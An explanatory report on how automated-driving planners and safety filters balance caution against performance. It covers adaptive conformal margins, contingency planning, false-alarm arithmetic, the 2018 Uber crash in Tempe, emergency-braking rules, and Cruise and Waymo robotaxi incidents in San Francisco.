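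Binny and Dixit's remedy is to drive with the new margin, record the errors again, recalculate the margin and repeat until it settles. They prove that it will settle if other drivers react mildly enough that changing the margin by a metre changes the next calculated margin by less than a metre. Nobody can be sure in advance that drivers will react this mildly. In the three-vehicle test, a version that recalibrated without retraining its predictor still missed 11% of the time, and its margins began to change again when the researchers ran it for more rounds. Even when the margin settles, the guarantee covers only the traffic in which it settled.

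### Adjusting the margin while driving

Adaptive conformal methods update the margin after every decision. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, build on a rule that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. The planner keeps a working risk level a, which it uses in place of ε to pick the rank, and changes it at each step:

new a = a + λ(ε − m)

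Here m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With ε at 5% and λ at 0.05, each miss lowers a by 0.0475, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.0025. Nineteen successes therefore cancel one miss. This pulls the long-run miss rate towards 5% however the traffic changes, without requiring the cases to be exchangeable.

However, the guarantee covers only an average over time. If a starts at 5%, the average can still be two percentage points off after 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. The misses can also cluster. Suppose every forecast is right for 38 seconds on a quiet road. By then a has climbed to 1 and the margin has shrunk to almost nothing. The car reaches a busy junction and misses 21 times in a row, for about two seconds, before a is back near zero. All the misses happened at the junction, but the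 miss rate over the whole stretch is 5.2%, about what the developer asked for.

Huriot and colleagues use the rule to decide when a learned safety filter should take over. After each step, the filter compares the safety value its neural network predicted with a value updated from the new camera images, and requires a larger margin if the predictions have been too optimistic. They tested it on a simulated car driving to a series of goals among obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method. With no filter, the car spent 287 steps per run in states the network rated unsafe and reached 5.9 goals. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140 unsafe steps, but also reduced the goals to 1.2. The adaptive filter with a 20% target improved on the fixed threshold, with 36 unsafe steps and the same 1.2 goals. With a 10% target, it had 20 unsafe steps and reached 0.8 goals.

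However, both filters removed most of the car's usefulness. The same network whose mistakes made the adaptive rule necessary also labelled which steps were unsafe, so the unsafe steps aren't a count of collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft".

### Waiting to see what happens

Some caution comes from committing to a plan too early. A car in the next lane may or may not cut in, and in two seconds it will probably be obvious which. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines a contingency policy as one that starts with the same short stretch of driving in every plausible future and branches afterwards. The car only has to commit to that first stretch, as long as a safe plan for each future can follow it.

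Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s on a motorway. A driver 50 metres ahead in the next lane, doing 20 m/s, might cut in, and the automated car must stay at least 30 metres behind if that happens. The gap closes at 5 m/s and can shrink by 20 metres.

A planner that prepares a single plan for the worst case brakes immediately. If the car brakes at 1.25 m/s² and then follows at 20 m/s, it covers 40 metres less in ten seconds than it would at a steady speed, a delay of 1.6 seconds even if the other driver stays in lane. Recalculating after two seconds would limit the delay to about 0.2 seconds, but the car would still have braked unnecessarily, and it would do so again for the next car it overtook.

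With a contingency plan, the automated car holds its speed for two seconds while the gap falls to 40 metres. If the driver then cuts in, the automated car brakes at 1.25 m/s², and the gap stops shrinking at exactly 30 metres. If the driver stays in lane, the automated car continues at the same speed and loses no time.

The first move sometimes has to slow the car. If the other car were only 40 metres ahead, holding speed for two seconds would use up all the spare room while the gap was still closing. The shared first move would then have to be gentle braking, say at 1 m/s², after which the car could either brake at 2.25 m/s² or speed up again.

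In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, a developer can weight each future by its probability, so that delays in unlikely futures count less. Whatever the weights, the plan must avoid a collision in every future it includes, and each of those futures should end in a state from which a safety filter could keep the car safe indefinitely. For those futures, the guarantee is stronger than a probability per trip, but it doesn't cover futures that the planner left out, such as a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard.

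Planning for every possible future isn't practical. Four nearby cars with two options each produce 16 combinations, and each later decision multiplies that number. CoPlanner samples a limited number of futures from a learned model, so it can prepare only for those it samples.

The planner also needs a branching time, which is when it assumes it will be clear which future is occurring. The first example assumed two seconds. If it took three, the car would need to brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1.25, and after four seconds it would have no spare room left. Assuming four seconds from the start would be safe, but the car would then have to slow down before it was clear whether it needed to. Zheng and colleagues report that some newer planners choose the branching time during the drive.

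### Narrowing down what another person might do

A planner can judge which future it is in by keeping a belief, meaning a probability for each thing another person might intend. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) further divides each intention into ways of carrying it out. For example, a driver who means to yield may slow gradually or brake suddenly. The planner updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the driver.

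If a driver is equally likely to yield or not, and drivers who intend to yield are four times as likely to slow slightly as those who don't, then the probability of yielding is 80% after the car observes slowing once. It rises to 94% after a second, independent observation and to 98% after a third.

A safety filter can use such a belief to stop guarding against unlikely possibilities. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a person crossing the road, who may be on foot or on a Segway. The filter allows for speeds of up to 2 m/s for a pedestrian and 8 m/s for a Segway rider. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 20%, it plans only for a pedestrian. The filter also accounts for what the car will learn as it approaches, so it can permit a move now if the car will be able to tell which it is in time to stay safe.

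Hu ran 1,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause a crash. With the belief-based filter, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of them and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that considered only positions and speeds, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%. The second filter's lower safety rate is odd, because in theory a filter that guards against everything should be safer. Both filters were neural approximations, so the belief-based one may have done better partly because it was easier to learn.

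The opponent also learned to deceive by moving in ways that kept the car's belief close to even, so the car couldn't tell in time what it was dealing with. This attacked an assumption in the filter's original proof, which is that the belief never rules out what the other person actually does.

Hu therefore used conformal prediction to measure how often the whole system fails. With a slightly stricter filter, the system failed in 438 of 20,000 simulated ten-second runs, which certified a safety rate of 97.34% with 99.999% confidence. The belief had wrongly excluded the opponent's real behaviour in 475 runs, and 338 of those failed. Shrinking the safe set much further raised the certified rate only to 98.7%.

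Hu got better results by training a separate classifier to recognise, from the starting conditions, when the belief was likely to be wrong, and testing the filter only on the remaining starts. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000 runs, which gave a certified success rate of 99.21%. The classifier rejected about 5% of starts, where the car would need a more cautious filter or a human driver.

This probabilistic guarantee is modest, since it still allows a failure in one of every 127 encounters. It holds for only one fixed opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, which seems likely, but the certificate doesn't cover them or a cleverer opponent.

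### Fitting the filter to the road

A worst-case filter also has to assume poor grip. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a single reachability filter that takes the road's edges and the tyres' grip as inputs, so it can restrict the vehicle less on a dry road than on a wet one.

The tests used a simulated racing controller tuned to overdrive the tyres, which left the track every time it ran without a filter. On 11 tracks absent from the training data, the adjustable filter kept the car in bounds in all 30 runs at each of six grip levels, from 0.4 to 2.0. A filter built only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in about half the runs at the two highest levels. With the true grip at 0.92, the adjustable filter averaged 13.07 m/s, compared with 13.16 m/s for a filter retrained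 for each track and 12.66 m/s for one that allowed for the worst grip within 10% of the estimate. Knowing the grip therefore made the car about 3% faster than guarding against a small error in it.

But the filter needs an accurate grip value. At a true grip of 0.92, it tolerated errors of about 0.1. The car left the track in 40% of runs when the value was 0.2 too low, in 43% when it was 0.2 too high, and in about 90% when the error was 0.3. Underestimating grip isn't reliably safe, because the filter's corrections no longer suit the car. On a more slippery track, with a true grip of 0.72, overestimating grip by 0.2 led to failure in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for underestimating it by the same amount.

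Sahin and colleagues also put the filter in a full-size electric car and told a professional driver to try to leave the course. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the boundaries in every session, including some in which the assumed grip was off by up to 0.12. This is impressive evidence from a car near the limit of its tyres, but every session was on dry pavement. The researchers describe the learned filter as uncertified, so it performed well in tests but has no formal guarantee. Thirty simulated runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%.

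### More caution where experience is thin

A car often can't measure what has changed. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) describes a safety filter that adjusts to how familiar the scene is to the neural network that drives the car. A second network reconstructs the driving network's sensor readings, and does so badly when they differ from the training data. The worse the reconstruction, the earlier and more gently the filter intervenes.

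The researchers compared this filter with two fixed ones over 60 simulated racing laps each. The tracks had sharper corners than the driving network had trained on. In half the tests, they also lowered the grip without changing the filter's model of the car.

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | — |
| Always cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
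| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the cautious one and slightly faster than the permissive one. All three filters are proven safe at the expected grip, so adjusting between them there doesn't reduce safety. At low grip none of them is, and the result depends on a coincidence. The second network can't detect grip, but it reacted to the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip happened to be most dangerous there. On an icy road that looked just like the training tracks, the filter would presumably have stayed permissive.

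The adaptive filter that Huriot and colleagues tested becomes more careful after its predictions fail. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a planner meant to be careful before the first failure. It uses several neural networks to predict how nearby vehicles will move, each trained on a different random resample of the same driving data. Their predictions agree when the planner has plenty of data but tend to diverge when it has little. The planner scores each possible action by the worst outcome that any network forecasts, then takes the one with the best score. It drove on in a test case that it had encountered 218 times in training, and braked in another that it had encountered 17 times.

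Zhou and colleagues tested the new planner on 300 simulated left turns across traffic, running each 50 times. A planner that maximised its expected score collided in 3.43% of runs and averaged 4.95 m/s. One that guarded against everything other vehicles could physically do had no collisions but averaged 1.02 m/s. The new planner, with five networks, also had no collisions and averaged 3.95 m/s, about 80% of the first planner's speed. The paper also reports speeds for rare and ordinary cases separately, but its averages imply that the mix of cases differed between planners, so only the overall speeds allow a fair comparison.

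The number of networks determines how cautious the planner is. With two, it averaged 4.57 m/s and avoided collisions in 99.2% of runs. With 20, it slowed to 3.19 m/s because a larger group is more likely to include one very pessimistic forecast, but it was no safer than with five.

The planner adds each crash to its data instead of keeping a list of places where it has failed. With enough data, the networks' predictions can agree on what makes a junction dangerous, so the planner can avoid the danger without creeping through every time. The safety argument assumes that at least one network is nearly correct. But the networks learn from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake, and the planner would then drive without extra caution.

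## Why do false alarms set a limit on caution?

A planner or safety filter can react only to what the car's perception software detects, and those detections are always somewhat uncertain. In a simple version, the software scores each possible hazard, and the car brakes when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer real hazards, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes, but it also makes the ride less smooth because the car brakes more often for plastic bags and shadows. Needless hard braking can also cause a crash, so beyond some point a lower threshold makes the car more dangerous.

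### The arithmetic of rare hazards

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about every 28 hours, or once a month for somebody who drives an hour a day. For the car to brake needlessly only once in 10,000 hours, the chance has to fall to about 2.8 in a billion. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would brake needlessly once a day instead of 360 times. Because errors a tenth of a second apart are closely related, the same error rate would in practice produce fewer, longer incidents.

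The number of false alarms a strict threshold causes depends on how well the sensors separate hazards from harmless scenes. Suppose the scores for harmless scenes follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Hazard scores have the same spread but average six points higher, or eight with a better sensor.

| Threshold | Time between needless stops | Hazards missed | Hazards missed with the better sensor |
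|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 100 seconds | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 4.75 | 28 hours | 11% | 0.06% |
| 5.83 | 10,000 hours | 43% | 1.5% |

Moving down the table makes the ride smoother, but the vehicle misses more hazards. The better sensor misses fewer hazards at any given false-alarm rate. Real scores probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, so achieving very low false-alarm rates would mean missing even more hazards than the table shows.

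Real emergencies are rare, which makes the choice harder. Suppose a car meets one every 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the strictest threshold in the table catches between five and six of the ten emergencies, with one needless stop. The middle threshold catches about nine, with 360 needless stops. It therefore adds about 110 needless stops for each extra emergency it catches. If more than one in 110 of those stops causes a crash as bad as the one the system prevents, the strictest threshold is safer.

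If a needless stop does harm c and a missed hazard does harm m, a car should brake when the probability of a real hazard is above c/(c + m). When a miss is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, this threshold is about 1%.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that needless stops occur less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of driving without one.

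### Waiting for more evidence

A car can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards by looking for longer. Averaging four measurements halves the random error if their errors are independent. A sensor that separates hazards from harmless scenes by three standard deviations in one measurement would then separate them by six. At ten measurements a second, the three extra measurements take 0.3 seconds.

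Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate* that regulators should pay attention to how developers balance accuracy against speed. They describe an autonomous car as a distributed system, a network of devices that each have only part of the information. One camera may detect a pedestrian whom another can't yet see, and reconciling their data takes time. Information from other cars or roadside cameras could give a fuller picture but would also create more conflicts to resolve.

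The right balance depends on where the car is. Cooper and Levy suggest that on an empty country road, a car that detects a possible pedestrian far ahead may do better by taking time to make sure. On a busy city street, an extra half-second of delay could be catastrophic.

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car must brake at once to stop in time. If it waits half a second for confirmation, it travels almost seven metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h. Waiting may not improve the decision, since a bag that looks solid will often still look solid half a second later.

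Faster computers and longer-range sensors can improve both speed and accuracy. A car can also slow gently while it gathers evidence, as in contingency planning.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 72 km/h under the control of Uber's driving software, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

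| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
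| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her when the car was more than 100 metres away, with ample room to stop. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It then predicted her path from how objects of the new type usually move, so it assumed a bicycle in a traffic lane was following that lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

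At 1.5 seconds the car planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It did not respond for one second because of a built-in pause that Uber called action suppression. During the pause, the software was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

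When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would make the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

Uber also limited how quickly the brakes could take effect. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, with about 22 metres left, it would have reached the same spot at about 50 km/h. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, it would have arrived at about 36 km/h. Removing the pause alone would therefore have achieved much less than removing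 it and letting the brakes act faster.

Uber had some reason to worry about abrupt stops. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count doesn't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

Two backups could have made up for the delay. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

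The other backup was the operator. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The software gave her no warning when the pause began. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

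The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A threshold set too high therefore doesn't fully explain the crash. Uber's measures against false alarms made the ride smoother by leaving rare emergencies to the operator, and Uber did too little to make sure the operator was watching.

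Uber might have achieved some of this smoothness without the risk. After the crash, it removed the pause, kept Volvo's braking active, and made the software retain an object's movement history when its label changed. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. These results are encouraging, but Uber was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, where a car can wait longer before braking, and the simulation repeated a crash that its engineers already understood.

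### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking faces the same problem in cars with human drivers. It brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted or has not braked hard enough. Drivers call its false alarms phantom braking. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla cars, after 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking while driver-assistance features were on. Complaints can reveal a problem, but many drivers never file one, so the number of complaints doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

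The technology also prevents many crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites an estimate that automatic emergency braking halves front-to-rear crashes. The document sets out a new standard, FMVSS 127, which NHTSA expects to save at least 362 lives a year. Manufacturers' earlier voluntary promise to fit the systems covered only speeds up to 40 km/h, but most deaths and injuries occur at higher speeds.

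Higher speeds require earlier decisions. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² can wait until it is seven metres from a stationary vehicle, but at 80 km/h it has to start braking 27 metres away, when its sensors have less detail to work with. The regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires cars to avoid a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. They must also avoid pedestrian dummies, including in the dark.

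The standard also limits false alarms. In specified tests, the system may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from the driver's braking. The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, a maker of test equipment, lists two such tests, in which the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks or passes between two vehicles that are not in its path.

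These tests can catch a system that brakes for common, harmless objects, but they are little guide to how often it will brake needlessly on real roads. No practical number of passes over a steel plate would be enough to tell one false alarm in 28 hours of driving from one in 10,000 hours. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog, bridges and overhead signs. NHTSA considered requiring manufacturers to document their development process or store data instead, but kept the track tests. Stored data from cars in use would be better evidence of how often false alarms occur.

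Drivers will have little protection from a badly tuned system, because the standard generally forbids a control that turns off emergency braking. The car industry's main US trade group asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, but NHTSA left it largely unchanged. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the group's president then said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

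The automatic emergency braking standard is due to apply to most new cars from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light in early tests. The agency also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA finalizes the change.

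Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) quotes a statement from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay". Most new cars already have some form of the technology, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 manufacturers have now kept their voluntary promise. The dispute is therefore about how well the systems must work. Lowering the threshold for braking might help today's cars pass the high-speed and night tests, but it would also cause more phantom braking. Better sensors could reduce both problems, which is the best argument for giving manufacturers more time, but people will die in the meantime in crashes that the standard would have prevented.

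### Braking earlier and more gently

Preventive braking, which Mobileye proposed in 2018, makes each false alarm less harmful, so more of them are acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that emergency systems wait until one or two seconds before a collision and then brake very hard. A false alarm frightens the driver and may cause a rear-end crash, so manufacturers set the threshold for braking high and accept more missed hazards.

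A system that brakes only when the time to collision is short also does not prevent a car from following too closely. A car travelling at 10 m/s behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s is two seconds from a collision only when the gap has shrunk to two centimetres. A preventive system would start braking whenever the gap fell below a version of the RSS safe distance calculated for gentle braking. Its deceleration would increase at a fixed rate, the jerk j, until it reached a set level, b. The system would stop braking once the gap was safe again, and the driver could switch it off.

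A car at speed v that is not already braking reaches full deceleration after T = b/j seconds. Its total stopping distance, if it is still moving by then, is

vT − jT³/6 + (v − jT²/2)²/(2b)

If braking builds up at 2 m/s³ (j) to a maximum of 4 m/s² (b), a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 69 metres to stop. A false alarm lasting half a second then slows the car by less than 1 km/h, compared with 16 km/h under emergency braking at 9 m/s². If a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm with gentle braking, the rule for when to brake allows the system to act when a hazard is about a hundredth as likely. In the table of thresholds above, moving from one false alarm in 10,000 hours to one in 28 hours would cut missed hazards from 43% to 11%.

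Braking this gradually requires a longer gap. If the car ahead is also travelling at 20 m/s and might brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 44 metres, compared with 25 metres if the following car could brake at 4 m/s² immediately. With these values, the system would intervene even when a driver kept the usual two-second gap of 40 metres. A higher jerk limit would shorten the required gap but make false alarms more noticeable.

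Preventive braking also works only when a hazard develops slowly enough. It could do little about a child who runs out from behind a parked van, so the car would still need emergency braking. In Tempe, the Uber car first detected an unknown object at about 100 metres. If it had started braking gently then, it would have stopped with about 30 metres to spare. But the software classified the object as outside the car's path, and a car that slowed for every unidentified object beside its lane would slow very often.

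Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that preventive braking would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. They compare this projection with a study of crash records, in which cars with existing warning and braking systems had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. In their wider argument for applying RSS to all crashes, they get the same 99% by assuming that the system fails in one of every 100 dangerous situations. If it failed in ten of every 100, the same reasoning would give about 90%. Neither the 99% nor the 90% accounts for drivers who switch the system off because its interventions annoy them.

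## What went wrong when robotaxis were too cautious or too bold?

The driver of an ordinary car can switch off an irritating braking system or take over when the software can't handle a situation, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. If it stops unnecessarily, it blocks the road until the software finds a way forward or someone elsewhere helps. If it drives too boldly, no one on board is ready to brake. Many of the best-known cases of both problems happened in San Francisco, first with cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and then with Waymo's.

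### Cruise in San Francisco

By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars from Cruise or Waymo got in its crews' way. Cars stopped in front of fire engines, or drove into emergency scenes and stayed there. In one case that month, the department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise replied that one car had soon moved off and the ambulance had room to pass the other.

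A smaller safety margin wouldn't have solved the problem of cars stopping near flashing lights, because a bolder car might have driven over a hose or through the middle of the scene. These stops look overcautious because they protect any firefighter who might step in front of the car. Human drivers pull aside for a siren, back out of a blocked street, or follow a firefighter's shouted instructions. A driverless car has to recognise what the crew is trying to do so that it can respond in the same way, or the crew needs a quick way to get it moved.

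The crash that ended Cruise's service in the city began when a human driver hit a pedestrian on the evening of 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at roughly 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained in its recall report that the software mistook the collision for a side impact and responded by pulling over out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

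Pulling over after a minor crash is usually responsible because it clears the lane. Under the Stanford center's analysis of minimal risk conditions, a car that stops in traffic when it could have reached the shoulder has failed. But the right choice also depends on the chance that someone is under the car. Suppose staying in the lane carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a second serious crash, and moving the car with someone under it does equal harm. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is there is below one in 1,000. That may well be true after a scrape with another car. The chance is far higher after a collision with a pedestrian whom the software can no longer locate, so the car should stay where it is.

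The car therefore moved the second time because its software misinterpreted the scene. A more cautious setting for speed or distance would not have prevented this, since the software treated the manoeuvre as the cautious option. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The suspension covered both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly document. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

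### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars had a reputation for timidity, which the company set out to change in 2025. Late that year, Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to run a large service on San Francisco's busy streets. People in the city had noticed the cars changing lanes and pulling away more readily.

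The reasoning makes sense for a growing fleet. One car that waits too long at a junction delays a few people behind it, but a thousand such cars can slow a whole district. Hesitant cars are also harder for other drivers to predict. But it's unclear from Waymo's explanation how much of the change came from better prediction, which could make the cars quicker without making them less safe, and how much from accepting smaller gaps.

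### School buses

That autumn, Waymo cars began driving past stopped school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car would slow or stop for the bus, but its software sometimes then classified the car as blocking the bus or another "priority vehicle", such as a public bus. The car would then drive on to clear the path while the lights were still flashing.

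Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them out of the way of buses, but it started to cause violations only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

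The recall report attributes the failure to a feature meant to make the cars considerate. The cars misread what the bus was about to do, and as a result they acted with too little caution. The report doesn't support blaming the broader push for assertive driving, although that push came in the same year and also led cars to move when a timid one would have waited.

More caution could have prevented these violations, though not the movement that dragged the pedestrian. A separate safety filter could have held the car still whenever it detected flashing red lights on a school bus, regardless of the prediction software's output. Waymo's remedy works similarly, by prioritizing staying stopped for the bus over making way for another vehicle. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It told reporters it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school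 buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during pick-up and drop-off times. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the 19 violations it had documented came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars without the fix, since the update took another 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

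That can't explain the incidents that followed. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it.

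### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. On that day they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, by the company's count. But a car would sometimes first send remote staff a request to check its assessment of the junction. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. With so many junctions dark at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited in the road for replies.

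This was too much caution. Each check was reasonable by itself, and the cars could mostly choose the right action, but the safeguard worked only if they didn't all need it at once.

The person who answers such a request usually advises the car rather than driving it. SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives to a vehicle driving itself. The car might send an image and a question, then use the answer in its own plan. A few people can support a large fleet this way because most cars rarely need help. Remote assistance also eases the conflict between caution and performance, since a car can request help when its software is uncertain, instead of acting on a guess or waiting indefinitely.

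This arrangement can fail quickly. In a simplified example, 1,000 cars share ten assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. A car stops when it sends a request and drives on when it gets an answer.

| Situation | Driving time between requests | Assistants | Average stop | Cars stopped at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 120 min | 10 | 30 s | 4 |
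| Power cut | 20 min | 10 | 30 min | 600 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 min | 20 | 5 min | 200 |
| Power cut, half the requests | 40 min | 10 | 10 min | 200 |
| Power cut, a third of the requests | 60 min | 10 | under 1 min | about 10 |

The second row follows from the limit of 20 answers a minute. At that rate, each of the 1,000 cars gets one answer every 50 minutes. It drives for 20 minutes between requests, so it spends the other 30 waiting. Requests have risen sixfold from a normal day, but the number of stopped cars has risen 150-fold. Real traffic would probably make this worse, because a stopped car can trap others behind it, including other robotaxis.

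Doubling the staff helps a great deal, but a company would have to keep the extra people available for an emergency that may come once a year. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and Waymo chose to do this. It sent its cars a software update that gives them information about local power outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures.

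Removing a safety check normally means accepting more risk, but this update probably improved the trade-off as well as shifting the balance towards performance. When a single signal looks dark, its lamp may be broken, or a sensor fault may be hiding a red light. If the whole neighbourhood is known to have lost power, the signal is almost certainly dark, and a person looking at the same image can add little. A car still has to judge whether other drivers at the junction will take turns.

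Remote assistance also needs a working connection. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach district, which Cruise attributed to heavy mobile network use during a music festival. A disaster can overload the network, knock out traffic lights and send fire engines onto the roads at the same time, so cars need a safe way to clear the road without remote help.

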